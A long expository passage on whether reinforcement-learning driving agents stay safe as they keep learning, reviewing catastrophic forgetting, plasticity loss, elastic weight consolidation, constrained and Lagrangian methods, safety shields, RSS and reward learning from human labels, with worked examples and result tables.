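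On a real street, the agent has to adapt from what it can safely observe. At the traffic light, one failed minute settled where the sensor was. The danger beside a truck is much harder to work out from experience. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the new town is one where children often play between parked vehicles, so that each fast pass has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision, and that in any other town the risk is practically zero. (These numbers are also invented.) After 100 fast passes without incident, the chance that this is the dangerous kind of town is

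0.1 × 0.999¹⁰⁰ / (0.1 × 0.999¹⁰⁰ + 0.9) ≈ 0.091

A hundred passes have lowered the probability that the town is dangerous only from 10% to 9.1%, so the agent has learned almost nothing. If the town is dangerous, those passes together carried a 10% risk of hitting somebody.

A car could learn faster from other evidence. If it detected footballs, scooters and children on the pavement, it could infer within minutes that it should slow down beside parked vehicles. But it could do so only if it had already learned elsewhere that children on the pavement make it more likely that another child is hidden behind a parked truck.

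## Does further learning erase safe behaviour?

The fifth premise of the argument for unaided learning is that a car which has learned to slow down beside parked trucks will still do so after a winter on motorways.

Human drivers seem to build on what they learn. *Uncertainty-Guided Never-Ending Learning to Drive*, by Lai, Ohn-Bar and colleagues, cites evidence that drivers' rate of fatal crashes falls to roughly a third in the decades after they get a licence. Neural networks are worse at this because the same parameters control behaviour in every situation, so training on something new can wipe out earlier behaviour. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. For example, a car may have learned to slow for stationary trucks in case someone steps out from behind them. On a motorway, it passes trucks on the hard shoulder, where hardly anyone steps out and braking only loses time. Each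 motorway trip may therefore weaken the car's habit of slowing, without supplying the near miss that would restore it.

Forgetting is not always total, as Brown and Young's maze agents showed.

### Networks that stop learning

A network can also lose its ability to learn anything new, which is called loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on thousands of small tasks in a row, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. The tasks did not get harder, but the networks' test accuracy fell from as high as 88% in the early tasks to about that of a simple linear model by the 2,000th.

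The team then trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk using PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. When they changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, the robot did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. Even when the friction stayed the same, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing every attempt. By then most of the units in its network had become inactive.

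At ten decisions a second, 20 million steps is about 560 hours of driving, though the timing would differ for a car's network. The agent lost a skill it already had just by continuing to train in an environment that had not changed. This is a problem for the argument, which assumes that extra experience is at worst useless.

Dohare and colleagues largely prevented the collapse with *continual backpropagation*, which resets a tiny share of the network's less-used units to random values at every step. They note that most developers avoid the problem by freezing a network before release and training a new one from scratch when they have enough new data.

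Noisy sensors may make a driving agent lose plasticity faster. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, added noise to three simulated control tasks and found that it could speed up the loss in the harder ones but helped the network stay adaptable in easier settings. The loss was greatest early in training, so a car might already have lost much of its plasticity by the time it is released.

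Remedies for either of the two problems can worsen the other. Holding a network's parameters nearly fixed can prevent forgetting, but the network then cannot learn much. Resetting parts of the network restores its ability to learn but may destroy something it needs. For example, a unit that matters only when a child runs into the road is rarely active, so a method that resets less-used units might well reset it.

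### Elastic weight consolidation

The best-known way to hold parameters still is *elastic weight consolidation*, or EWC. After the agent has learned one task, the software saves its parameters θ* and estimates how important each of them is. During the next task it minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) × the sum over i of Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_new is the ordinary training loss for the new task, λ sets the overall strength of the protection, and Fᵢ is the importance of parameter i:

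Fᵢ ≈ the average of (∂ log π(a | s) / ∂θᵢ)² over a sample of steps from the old task

A parameter has a high F if a small change to it would greatly change the probability of the actions the agent took, and training penalises changes to that parameter heavily.

Suppose the new task would move a parameter from 0 to 1, with a loss of ½(θ − 1)², and λ is 1. The best compromise is θ = 1/(1 + F), where F is the parameter's importance. A parameter with an importance of 9 moves only to 0.1, while one with an importance of 0.1 moves to 0.91. But if the loss for the new task were 100 times as large, the important parameter would move to 0.92. A strong enough reward can therefore still move important parameters a long way.

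Because F is an average, it also undervalues rare hazards. Imagine one parameter that matters only beside parked trucks, with a squared derivative of 100 on one step in 10,000 and 0 on all the others. Another helps to keep the car in its lane and has a squared derivative of 1 on every step. The truck parameter gets an importance of 0.01 and the lane parameter gets 1, so the software protects lane-keeping a hundred times more strongly. (These numbers are invented.)

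### Damaged robots and a coffee mug

In April 2026, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, tested directly whether robots stay safe as they go on learning. They used three simulated benchmarks:

- A *half-cheetah*, a two-legged running robot, earns reward for speed but has a cost of 1 for every step above 3.2 metres per second. Every million steps it loses a leg or gets one back.
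- A four-legged *ant* has a similar speed limit and loses two legs at a time.
- A robot arm learns to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer, then goes through the three tasks again. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its goal, and the cost is the angle at which the mug tips.

The team compared eight methods, with five training runs of each, and told the software when a task changed. One was plain PPO. Three were safe-learning methods designed to maximise reward within a cost limit, as in a constrained decision process. Two others, PPO with EWC and experience replay, were designed to resist forgetting. Experience replay mixes old recordings into new training.

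The last two combined safety with EWC in different ways. Safe EWC subtracts the cost from the reward:

new reward = r − 5c

For the half-cheetah, whose reward is roughly its speed, exceeding the speed limit would be worthwhile only above about 8.2 metres per second. Cost-Fisher EWC changes the importance estimate instead of the reward, dividing each step's contribution by 1 + c. This is meant to let the network change the parameters behind unsafe actions more freely while protecting the rest.

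Forgetting in the table is the share of the agent's improvement on a task that had disappeared when it next met that task.

| Method | Half-cheetah cost | Half-cheetah forgetting | Ant cost | Arm success | Arm cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7,368 | 24% | 9,181 | 0.89 | 112,210 |
| CPO (safe learning) | 496 | 59% | 886 | 0.85 | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lag (safe learning) | 831 | 28% | 1,010 | 0.12 | 55,758 |
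| CPPO-PID (safe learning) | 577 | 24% | 801 | 0.01 | 18,057 |
| PPO with EWC | 6,423 | 24% | 11,062 | 0.88 | 130,253 |
| Experience replay | 667 | 17% | ran out of memory | ran out of memory | ran out of memory |
| Safe EWC | 393 | 18% | 312 | 0.14 | 25,014 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 6,294 | 22% | 11,209 | 0.79 | 126,259 |

Safe EWC had the lowest cost on both running robots. Its lead on the ant is clear. On the half-cheetah, its cost of 393 varied by about 450 either way, so its lead over constrained policy optimisation (CPO), at 496, means little. Both costs are far below the 7,368 of plain PPO. CPO showed the most forgetting there. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control* (2025), which introduced Safe EWC, had also reported more forgetting with CPO than with PPO with EWC.

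It is hard to tell how much EWC contributed to the safety of Safe EWC. Adding EWC to plain PPO left forgetting on the half-cheetah unchanged and lowered the cost only from 7,368 to 6,423. Nearly all the improvement came when the team also subtracted the cost from the reward, but the team did not test that subtraction without EWC.

Coursey and colleagues tested adding the cost to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward, and the results were identical to those of PPO with EWC in every figure. The researchers suggest that the penalty was too weak, but it may have had no effect at all. A cost that the robot has already incurred is a fixed number, so changing the parameters cannot reduce it unless the software links the cost to the actions that caused it.

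### Did the robots forget safety or only skill?

The robot arm gives the most direct evidence of forgotten safety. When the task changed from the tap to the button, the arm trained with CPO suddenly tipped the mug much more, although the rule about the mug was the same. Tipping spiked again when the button task returned. The first spike may only show that safe behaviour around the mug did not carry over to a new movement, which would be a failure of the fourth premise. The second is better evidence of forgetting, because the arm had already practised the button task.

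Safe EWC had no such spikes, but its success rate on the arm tasks was 0.14, compared with 0.85 for CPO. The arm seldom reached the button, so it had fewer chances to hit the mug on the way.

The running robots have a similar problem, since a robot that has forgotten how to run cannot break a speed limit. Experience replay had a low safety cost on the half-cheetah largely because it ran poorly, earning only a quarter of PPO's reward. These two benchmarks can therefore make forgetting look safe. For a car approaching a parked truck, forgetting would be dangerous, because motorway practice would maintain its ability to drive at 50 km/h while it forgot how to respond to the truck.

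Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Who Improves the Robot?*, an October survey of self-improving robots, that a robot can stay good at its task while becoming less safe. They base this on the experiments of Coursey and colleagues, so it is not independent evidence. They recommend testing an updated robot in both its old and new conditions, and doing so straight after the update, because an average over finished policies can hide earlier failures.

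### A real arm that keeps learning

Independent evidence comes from a physical robot. In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated industrial arm to reach four targets while varying the strength of its joints and the noise in its sensors. They then continued training on the real arm, one target at a time, with 100 attempts per target. If a joint turned too far, the attempt ended and the arm received a penalty.

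They compared four kinds of further training:

| Further training | Result |
|---|---|
| Reward only | Overshot the target, hit the safety limits and did not recover |
| Reward and EWC | The same |
| Reward and cost | Became safer on the current target, but did worse on the others |
| Reward, cost and EWC | Became safer on the current target and kept most of its ability on the others |

The second row matters most for the fifth premise because this arm had learned in the simulator to stay within its limits. In the tests by Coursey and colleagues, PPO with EWC had never trained with a cost, so it had no safe behaviour to keep. This arm lost much of its safe behaviour even though EWC penalised changes to its parameters. The reward for getting closer to the target apparently outweighed that penalty.

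Of the four methods, only using both the cost and EWC gave the arm a better combined score over all four targets than it had before it started learning on the real machine. But EWC also made the arm slower to become safe where the policy from the simulator was unsafe, because it preserves unsafe behaviour as well as safe behaviour.

In a harder task, grasping a box, the same method raised the real robot's success rate from 20% to 60% and lowered the measured cost to zero. These figures are averages over only five training runs, with the box in one position. Still, the robot became both safer and more capable through its own practice, as we would expect if the argument is right. It had a separate cost signal to learn from, and its mistakes did no damage because it stopped before reaching its mechanical limits. Josifovski and colleagues also assume that the real robot stays within the range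 of conditions covered by the simulator, and their method cannot detect when it leaves that range.

### Setting hard limits on the parameters

A spring can always stretch, so Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, put a wall around the parameters instead. They proved that, under certain assumptions, no amount of further training can make their agent choose an unsafe action in its old task. The method has three steps:

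1. List every state of the old task in which some action is unsafe, and record which actions are safe there.
2. Find a box around the current parameters, as large as possible, within which every policy prefers a safe action in all those states.
3. Train on the new task with any algorithm, and after each update move any parameter that has left the box back to its edge.

The second step has to cover infinitely many policies, so the software calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a tiny network slows down whenever 2w₁ − w₂ is above 0, with parameters w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5. If each parameter can move by up to 0.3, the lowest possible value is 2 × 0.7 − 0.8 = 0.6, so every policy in the box slows down. If each can move by up to 0.6, the lowest value is 2 × 0.4 − 1.1 = −0.3, so the box is too big because it includes policies that don't slow down.

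In a full network, the software checks that the total probability of the safe actions exceeds M/(1 + M), where M is the number of safe actions in the state. With two safe actions, for example, the total must exceed two-thirds. At least one safe action then has a probability above one-third, while the unsafe actions together have less than one-third, so the most probable action is safe.

The team tested SafeAdapt on Frozen Lake, a small grid on which an agent must reach a goal without falling into holes. After the agent had learned to cross one lake safely, they trained it on a second lake with holes in different places, then returned it to the first. The results are averages over ten runs.

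| Training on the second lake | Safe choices at the first lake's dangerous squares | Safe trips on the first lake | Successful trips on the first lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 88% | 10% | 0% |
| PPO with EWC | 94% | 60% | 30% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 90% |

All three agents crossed the second lake every time, so a developer who tested only the new task would have seen no difference between them. The plain agent still chose safely at 88% of the dangerous squares on the old lake, yet only 10% of its trips were safe. Forgetting the safe choice at even a few squares can make most trips unsafe if the agent passes those squares on nearly every trip.

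In a second game the agent had to collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones. SafeAdapt again kept every choice safe, but the agent's reward on the old task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as with plain PPO. An agent can evidently lose either safety or skill while keeping the other. On larger lakes of up to 8 by 8 squares, the agent stayed perfectly safe on the old task, with a modest drop in performance on the new one.

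The proof requires a finite list of states, as in a grid, so it does not cover a street. It also counts an action as unsafe if it has any chance of leading to harm, and it requires every state to have at least one safe action, which may not be true for a car already passing a parked truck.

The guarantee has two further limits that matter for a car that learns in service. It covers only the old task, so it does not limit how often the agent falls through the ice while learning the new lake. It also applies only when the agent takes its most probable action, which an exploring agent does not always do.

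### Gradual change and real roads

Most roads change more gradually than a robot's body does when it loses a leg, which probably makes learning easier. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) repeatedly trained a network on the same images of handwritten digits with new random labels. When the labels changed abruptly, accuracy fell from 100% to the level of guessing after 50 sets of labels. When each set blended into the next in steps of 2%, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. The paper's experiments used image and text tasks in which, unlike in driving, the network's behaviour did not affect the data it received next.

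Chua, Precup and Richards (2026), in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, tested reinforcement learning on simulated robots whose weight gradually drifted up and down. Methods that protected old parameters, including EWC, earned more reward than methods that reset part of the network. A larger network did not make up for the lack of protection. This suggests that forgetting is the bigger problem when the world changes slowly. However, the team measured only reward, and a robot can earn more reward while becoming less safe.

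Gradual change also makes it harder to decide what to protect. EWC requires a moment at which to save the old parameters, and Coursey and colleagues provided one by announcing each new task. There is no such announcement when a car's brakes wear down or a street fills up with electric scooters. A developer could save the parameters once, at release, as Josifovski and colleagues did when their arm left the simulator. This would help preserve what the car knew on its first day, but it would not specially protect a lesson from a near miss six months later, and the fifth premise requires the car to keep such lessons.

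The networks in these experiments were also small. The network that controlled the real arm in the reaching task had two layers of 64 units, while driving policies can have many millions of parameters. A large network may have more capacity to learn new behaviour without disturbing what it learned before, but the experiments on safety do not test this.

Driving researchers have so far studied how policies adapt more than how they retain what they have learned. Lai and colleagues trained a driving policy on a continuous stream of online videos, with a memory of earlier examples to prevent forgetting. The memory prioritises examples for which five networks give differing estimates of what the driver did. The newest of n video collections has a weight of 1/n in training, so the hundredth counts for only 1%. This protects old knowledge well, but the policy learns to copy human paths and receives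 no penalty for collisions, so its training loss is poor evidence of safety.

The collision figures for SAGE after its change of route, and for the agent that Uddin and colleagues adapted to a third town, come from driving in the new place. To measure forgetting, a tester has to take the adapted agent back to the old place. A few days of driving there would be enough to test it on common hazards. But if the car forgot to slow down for a hazard as rare as the pedestrian behind the truck, it could drive for years before its total reward fell. An engineer could catch the mistake much sooner by running each new version past simulated trucks and checking its speed, but the car would then no longer be learning without supervision.

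## Can safety be secured without a complete reward function?

An engineer who tests each new policy against simulated trucks keeps part of the car's safety outside its reward function. Researchers have taken this idea much further. A designer can avoid setting a penalty for every danger by putting a limit on harm, forbidding certain actions outright, or having software infer what people care about from their judgments of the driving. Somebody still has to know that a blocked view is dangerous, but they express that knowledge in a different form under each method, and some forms are much easier to get right than others.

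### A limit in place of a penalty

A constrained decision process asks the designer how much harm is acceptable, such as one collision in 200,000 passes, instead of how many points a collision should lose. The standard way to solve it is the Lagrangian method. *SGPC* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, states the problem in essentially this form:

minimise over λ ≥ 0, and maximise over π: V_r(π) − λ × (V_c(π) − κ)

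As before, V_r is the expected return, V_c the expected cost and κ the limit. The multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost, and the algorithm finds it by repeating three steps:

1. Drive with the current policy and measure its cost.
2. Improve the policy, using r − λc as its reward.
3. Change the price to λ + η × (measured cost − κ), or to zero if that is negative.

The step size η sets how fast the price moves. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of violations.

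The second step is ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty of λ for each unit of cost. A constrained agent therefore maximises a reward that includes a collision penalty, and the only difference is that the algorithm chooses the penalty. In the truck example, a fast pass earns 1 extra point and leads to one collision in 100,000 passes. If a slow pass is practically safe, the agent will pass fast when λ is below 100,000 and slowly when it is above. With a limit of one collision in 200,000 passes, λ must rise to about 100,000, and at 110,000 the agent always slows down.

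Now fix λ at 110,000 and move the car to a town where trucks tend to park just before traffic lights. A fast pass there often catches the green light, so it earns 3 points more than a slow one. The expected penalty is still only 1.1 points, and the agent goes back to passing fast. It will hit somebody once in 100,000 passes, twice the limit, although the trucks are no more dangerous than before. Solving the problem again in the new town would push the price to about 300,000. (All these numbers are invented.)

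Experiments confirm that the right weight depends on the environment. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests of fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000 in five simulated tasks, to find the highest weight at which agents kept at least 75% of the return they earned without a penalty. That weight was 1 in a small navigation task, 10 for a running half-cheetah and 30 for a four-legged ant. Even in two similar tasks, where a robot travels to a goal, it was 30 for a point-like robot and 10 for a car-like one. The paper's method therefore lets λ keep changing after deployment.

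A car in service would struggle to do the same with collisions. In the truck example, each pass without a collision lowers λ by η/200,000, and each collision raises it by about η. So λ holds steady only if the car hits somebody about once in 200,000 passes. If the car drives more safely than that, λ falls until driving fast scores higher again. The designer could constrain near misses instead, but would then need to know how near misses relate to crashes for each kind of hazard.

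### Overshooting the limit

The penalty λ also tends to overshoot. In the truck example, the agent's behaviour switches when λ passes 100,000, but λ keeps rising until the measured cost falls, which happens only after the policy has changed. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced violations during training to this kind of overshoot. The usual update responds to accumulated excess cost. They added terms that respond to the present excess and to how quickly cost is rising, much as a driver eases off before reaching the speed limit. Their method got the best results up to that point on a standard set of robot tasks.

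The benefit is less clear elsewhere. *Sauté RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between this controller and the ordinary update, even after a lot of tuning. It also gives the spread of costs for a car-like robot during training:

| Method | Average cost | Cost exceeded in 10% of runs | Cost exceeded in 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| Lagrangian with the added terms | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
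| Sauté | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The Lagrangian agent had a lower average cost than the agent with no safety method, but its worst runs had higher costs, which the average alone would not show. Sauté adds the remaining cost allowance to the state, so the agent can act differently when little is left. This removed nearly all the cost and reduced the task reward by about 5%.

More recent work still tries to stabilise the penalty weight λ. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) describes earlier controllers as needing retuning for each environment, and proposes one that adjusts itself. It also divides the whole objective by 1 + λ, so that a large λ does not cause abrupt changes to the policy.

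*Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes software that adjusts the limit to the traffic density and the passenger's tolerance for risk, so a nervous passenger gets a lower limit. The costs cover three predicted outcomes, which are running out of ramp, hitting another vehicle and finding the target lane occupied. In simulation, this reduced safety violations without slowing the traffic. The researchers did not have to decide how much a collision should count against the reward, but they did have to choose those three costs, and other drivers on the motorway have no say in the passenger's setting. The software also predicts the result of each manoeuvre before the car carries it out, and rejects the manoeuvre if it would lead to a collision.

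### Shields before and after the choice

That last check is called a shield. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds. A *post-shield* checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe. A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses. At the parked truck, a post-shield would replace a chosen speed of 50 km/h with 20 km/h, while a pre-shield would let the agent choose only speeds up to 20 km/h.

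A post-shield also needs a safe action to replace the one it rejects. According to Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, most shields pick a safe action at random or hand over to a fixed fallback controller, ignoring how the replacement affects the rest of the journey. Their shield simulates the safe options a few steps ahead and picks a promising one, though so far only in grid worlds.

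Shields have an advantage for a car that keeps learning. In *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski (2024) points out that proving a driving policy safe in advance means checking every traffic situation it could meet, and repeating the check after every update. A shield checks only the action the agent is about to take. It works the same way after each update, and further learning cannot erase it because the learning algorithm does not change it.

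Shielding can also prevent violations that a good score would hide. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent crossing slippery ground beside lava. Without a shield, the agent earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training, whereas shielded agents had only a few accidents.

### The junction experiment

The classic driving example is Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*. Their car turns left at a junction without traffic lights, where it may meet another car and a pedestrian. It has four commands: brake hard, brake moderately, hold speed and accelerate. For each arrangement of positions and speeds, the software computes the best achievable probability of finishing the turn without a collision after each command:

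P(s, a) = the sum over s′ of Pr(s′ | s, a) × (the highest P(s′, a′) over all a′)

Here s′ is a possible next state. P is 1 once the car has finished the turn and 0 after a collision. The software repeats the calculation until the values of P stop changing. The agent may choose only commands whose P is above 0.9999. If there are none, the car uses the safest command available.

For the scenes with both a car and a pedestrian, the team computed the permitted commands for each road user separately and allowed only those on both lists, with hard braking as the fallback. They ran 10,000 simulations of each policy:

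| Policy | Collisions | Average steps to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 3.62% | 42 |
| Reinforcement learning with a collision penalty | 0.96% | 22 |
| Random choice among permitted commands | 0% | 87 |
| Reinforcement learning among permitted commands | 0% | 28 |

Even an agent that chose actions at random was safe, so the safety must have come from the filter. The team also tried collision penalties between 1 and 5 for the ordinary agent. None matched the filter, and with a penalty of 5 the car never left its starting position.

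Ten thousand simulations without a collision do not rule out a collision rate that would matter on the road. A policy that collided on average once in 10,000 turns, which a threshold of 0.9999 allows, would have a 37% chance of passing the same test. At that rate, a car making ten such turns a day would collide about once every three years. Bouton and colleagues acknowledge that more simulations might produce collisions.

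The calculation also used a simple model of other people, in which pedestrians walk at about 1 metre per second with random variations, the other driver yields to them, and the car knows which way everyone is going. The guarantee applies to streets where these assumptions hold, or where people behave more safely than assumed.

### Small risks add up

Heck and colleagues show that standard shields that check one action at a time do not limit the total risk of a journey. The filter at the junction seems to have the same weakness. Suppose a command has a 0.00009 chance of causing a collision, and the car could otherwise finish in complete safety. Its P is 0.99991, so the filter permits it. An agent that chose such a command at each of 28 steps would run a total risk of about 0.25%, or 25 times what the threshold suggests. This did not appear in the simulations, but the step-by-step check does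 not rule it out.

Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can both guarantee a limit on total risk and avoid interfering with any agent that is already safe enough. Suppose traffic sends a car past a school on half its trips and past a market on the other half, and the risk limit allows a risky manoeuvre in one place but not both. When the car is at the school, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done at the market. If it permits the manoeuvre in both places, some agents will exceed the limit, but if it forbids the manoeuvre at the school, it interferes with an agent that would have taken the risk only there. Their best practical solution is a shield that starts out cautious and permits more as it records what the agent tries to do. This shield stays within the limit but can need a very large record.

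Looking further ahead helps too. Accelerating towards a green light may be safe now but leave too little room to stop when it turns red. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, therefore judge a whole manoeuvre, such as driving to the next junction, by the average over its possible courses of

P(first step safe) × P(second step safe) × … × P(last step safe)

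A network learns from experience to estimate how safe each manoeuvre is, and the shield multiplies the manoeuvre's probability by that estimate. Suppose the agent would accelerate 90% of the time and brake 10% of the time, and the safety estimates are 0.2 and 1. The weights become 0.18 and 0.10, so the agent still accelerates 64% of the time. The shield makes a dangerous manoeuvre less likely but doesn't block it, and it works better as the manoeuvre's safety estimate approaches zero. In a simulated city grid, where Ascari and colleagues gave the shield correct safety rules and noise-free sensors, it cut violations during training by 83% compared with a Lagrangian agent choosing among the same manoeuvres.

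### Learned desires and a planner with rules

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who calculated how badly rare crashes distort an average, proposed building safety rules into the driving system. They split the policy into a learned part and a planner that does not learn. The learned part chooses "desires": a target speed, a position across the lanes, and for each nearby vehicle whether to give way, go first or keep clear. The planner then looks for the path that best satisfies those desires without breaking any hard constraint. For example, the path may not leave the road or come close to where another vehicle will be at about the same time.

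If the desire is to give way, the car should reach the crossing point at least half a second after the other vehicle. The planner penalises a path that arrives only 0.2 seconds after it, because that is 0.3 seconds too early. The planner can trade this preference against speed or smoothness, but it must reject any path through another vehicle, however much time that path would save.

The team showed the system on a double merge, where two streams of traffic have to cross into each other's lanes. They presented this only as a demonstration because it relied on the company's own software and data. The planner looked one second ahead, but a car at 50 km/h needs more than two seconds to stop. A path can therefore satisfy every constraint for the next second and still lead to an unavoidable crash.

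Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, which the same researchers proposed at the driving-technology company Mobileye in 2017, deals with this by reasoning about stopping distances. Its best-known rule sets the minimum gap to the vehicle in front:

gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

The car drives at speed v and the vehicle ahead at speed w. During the response time ρ, the car may still be accelerating at a. It then brakes at b or harder, while the vehicle ahead may brake as hard as B. If both are travelling at 50 km/h, ρ is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s² and B is 8 m/s², the required gap is 23 metres when b is 4 m/s² and 9 metres when b is 8 m/s². The formula is exact, but someone has to supply the values for response time, acceleration and braking. RSS also requires caution where the view is blocked, so the designer has to assume how fast a hidden person might reasonably emerge.

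### What happens in realistic simulators

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) used a similar safe-distance formula to decide whether a car in the CARLA simulator could speed up, slow down, hold its speed or change lane. The car had no collisions in normal multi-lane traffic, but it collided in 13.4% of drives when nearby vehicles suddenly forced their way into its lane.

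On an adversarial two-lane road, their agent avoided collisions in 93% of drives, compared with 38% for a Lagrangian agent and 5% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The Lagrangian agent also crashed in 43% of ordinary merges, so it was probably a weak example of the Lagrangian approach. The simulator gave all the agents the true positions of other vehicles, and none drove faster than 36 km/h.

The collisions show what can happen when rules conflict. If the vehicle ahead is too close, the car should slow down, but slowing down is unsafe if the vehicle behind is also too close. If changing lane is unsafe too, Yan and colleagues allow the car only to hold its speed, which is the least bad of the available actions but may still end in a crash.

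Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, describes a similar case with pedestrians. In a simulated car park, the software creates a separate shield for each pedestrian the car detects and permits only the actions that all the shields allow. In principle, the car might have to accelerate to avoid one pedestrian and brake to avoid another, and the thesis does not define what it should do then. This conflict never arose in the experiments, because hard braking is nearly always safe at low speed.

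These shields produced gentler driving than an ordinary automatic emergency brake. In 20 scenes that would have ended in a collision without intervention, average jerk, a measure of how abruptly a car speeds up and slows down, was 0.65 with the shield and 1.00 with the emergency brake, though results varied widely between scenes. The emergency brake operated 19% of the time when it worked alone and 8% of the time when both systems were active.

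Caution becomes a bigger problem when information arrives late. In separate tests in CARLA, Cano Córdoba gave the shield observations up to 1.5 seconds old. The shield had to allow for everything other road users could have done since, so it braked earlier when the observations were older. It prevented every collision, but the thesis concludes that such shields are not ready for current cars, partly because they can make driving needlessly slow. Krasowski describes the extreme case, in which a safety rule is so broad that standing still is the only provably safe action at a city junction.

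There is another gap if the software creates one shield per detected pedestrian, because a child hidden behind the parked truck gets no shield. An engineer can add an imaginary pedestrian behind every parked vehicle, but has to anticipate the need and decide how fast that pedestrian runs.

### Treating the written reward as a clue

The remaining approach keeps a reward or cost function but does not take the designer's first attempt at face value. In *inverse reward design*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, the agent treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer really wanted:

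P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward, training roads) × P(true reward)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The middle term is high when the written reward leads to driving that would also score well under the true reward, on the roads the designer had in mind. Suppose those roads had no parked vehicles. A designer who worries about blocked views and one who doesn't could then have written the same reward, so the written reward is no evidence of which kind of designer wrote it. When the agent meets its first parked truck, it should still allow that passing it fast may be very bad, and a cautious agent will slow down.

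This helps in situations the designer didn't consider, but it can backfire in those the designer misjudged. If the training roads were full of parked trucks and the reward function rewarded passing them fast, the agent will take that as evidence that the designer didn't mind fast passes.

### Labels and comparisons

People who cannot write down a reward can often still say which of two drives they prefer. The usual model turns such choices into a reward R by assuming that

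P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If 80% of people prefer drive A to drive B, A's reward should be ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.4 points, higher than B's. A network then learns an R that fits many such choices. But people judge only what they see. If they watch two clips of a car passing a truck, and nobody steps out in either, many may prefer the faster one, and the learned R will give it the higher reward.

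Safety labels ask a narrower question. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, show a person a whole drive, cut it into segments, and ask whether anything unsafe happened in each one. The software gives every moment the label of its segment and trains a classifier on them, which in the ideal case learns

P(safe) = times seen in safe segments / times seen in all segments

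If P(safe) is below one half, the moment gets a cost of 1, and a Lagrangian method then trains the agent to keep its total cost within a limit. Suppose waiting at a crossing appears in 30 safe segments and in 50 that also contain a dangerous overtake. Only 30 of the 80 segments are safe, so P(safe) is 0.375 and the software wrongly treats waiting as unsafe. Shorter segments reduce such errors but mean more work for the person judging them.

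With enough correct labels, the only mistakes are safe moments judged unsafe. An unsafe moment never appears in a segment labelled safe, so an agent that stays within the learned limit also stays within the true one. In a simulated running task, agents trained this way broke the safety rule on 0.06% of steps, compared with 59% for an earlier method, but earned about a quarter less reward than an agent that knew the true cost. Chirra and colleagues also report near-optimal results in simulated driving. *TraCeS* (2025) continues this work with labels on whole runs, again on standard simulated tasks.

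The guarantee depends on the person labelling correctly. A fast pass beside a truck looks safe when nothing goes wrong, so someone who looks only for collisions and near misses will not mark it as unsafe, although someone who thinks like a driving instructor will.

### Rewards from models that read images and text

Software can label recordings too. Asodia, Feng and Fallah (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking*, worked on almost exactly the hazard at the parked truck, a pedestrian crossing with a blocked view. A neural network sorts each pixel of a camera image into one of 28 classes, such as road, vehicle and pedestrian. The software then adds up three risk factors:

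- a pedestrian in view, with a higher risk on the road than on the pavement
- a crossing in view, with a higher risk if vehicles hide part of it
- a pedestrian who was visible a moment ago and has disappeared

If the total is high enough, the reward switches from encouraging speed to penalising it near pedestrians. The labels closely matched those computed in a simulator, and an agent trained on them was competitive with other methods.

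This list is sensible and contains what most reward functions leave out. But a truck parked away from any crossing triggers none of the three factors unless somebody has just walked behind it, so the reward there still encourages speed. The penalty also depends on the distance to the pedestrian, which a camera cannot measure when the pedestrian is hidden. Asodia and colleagues wrote the list by hand, and the network only detects the factors on it.

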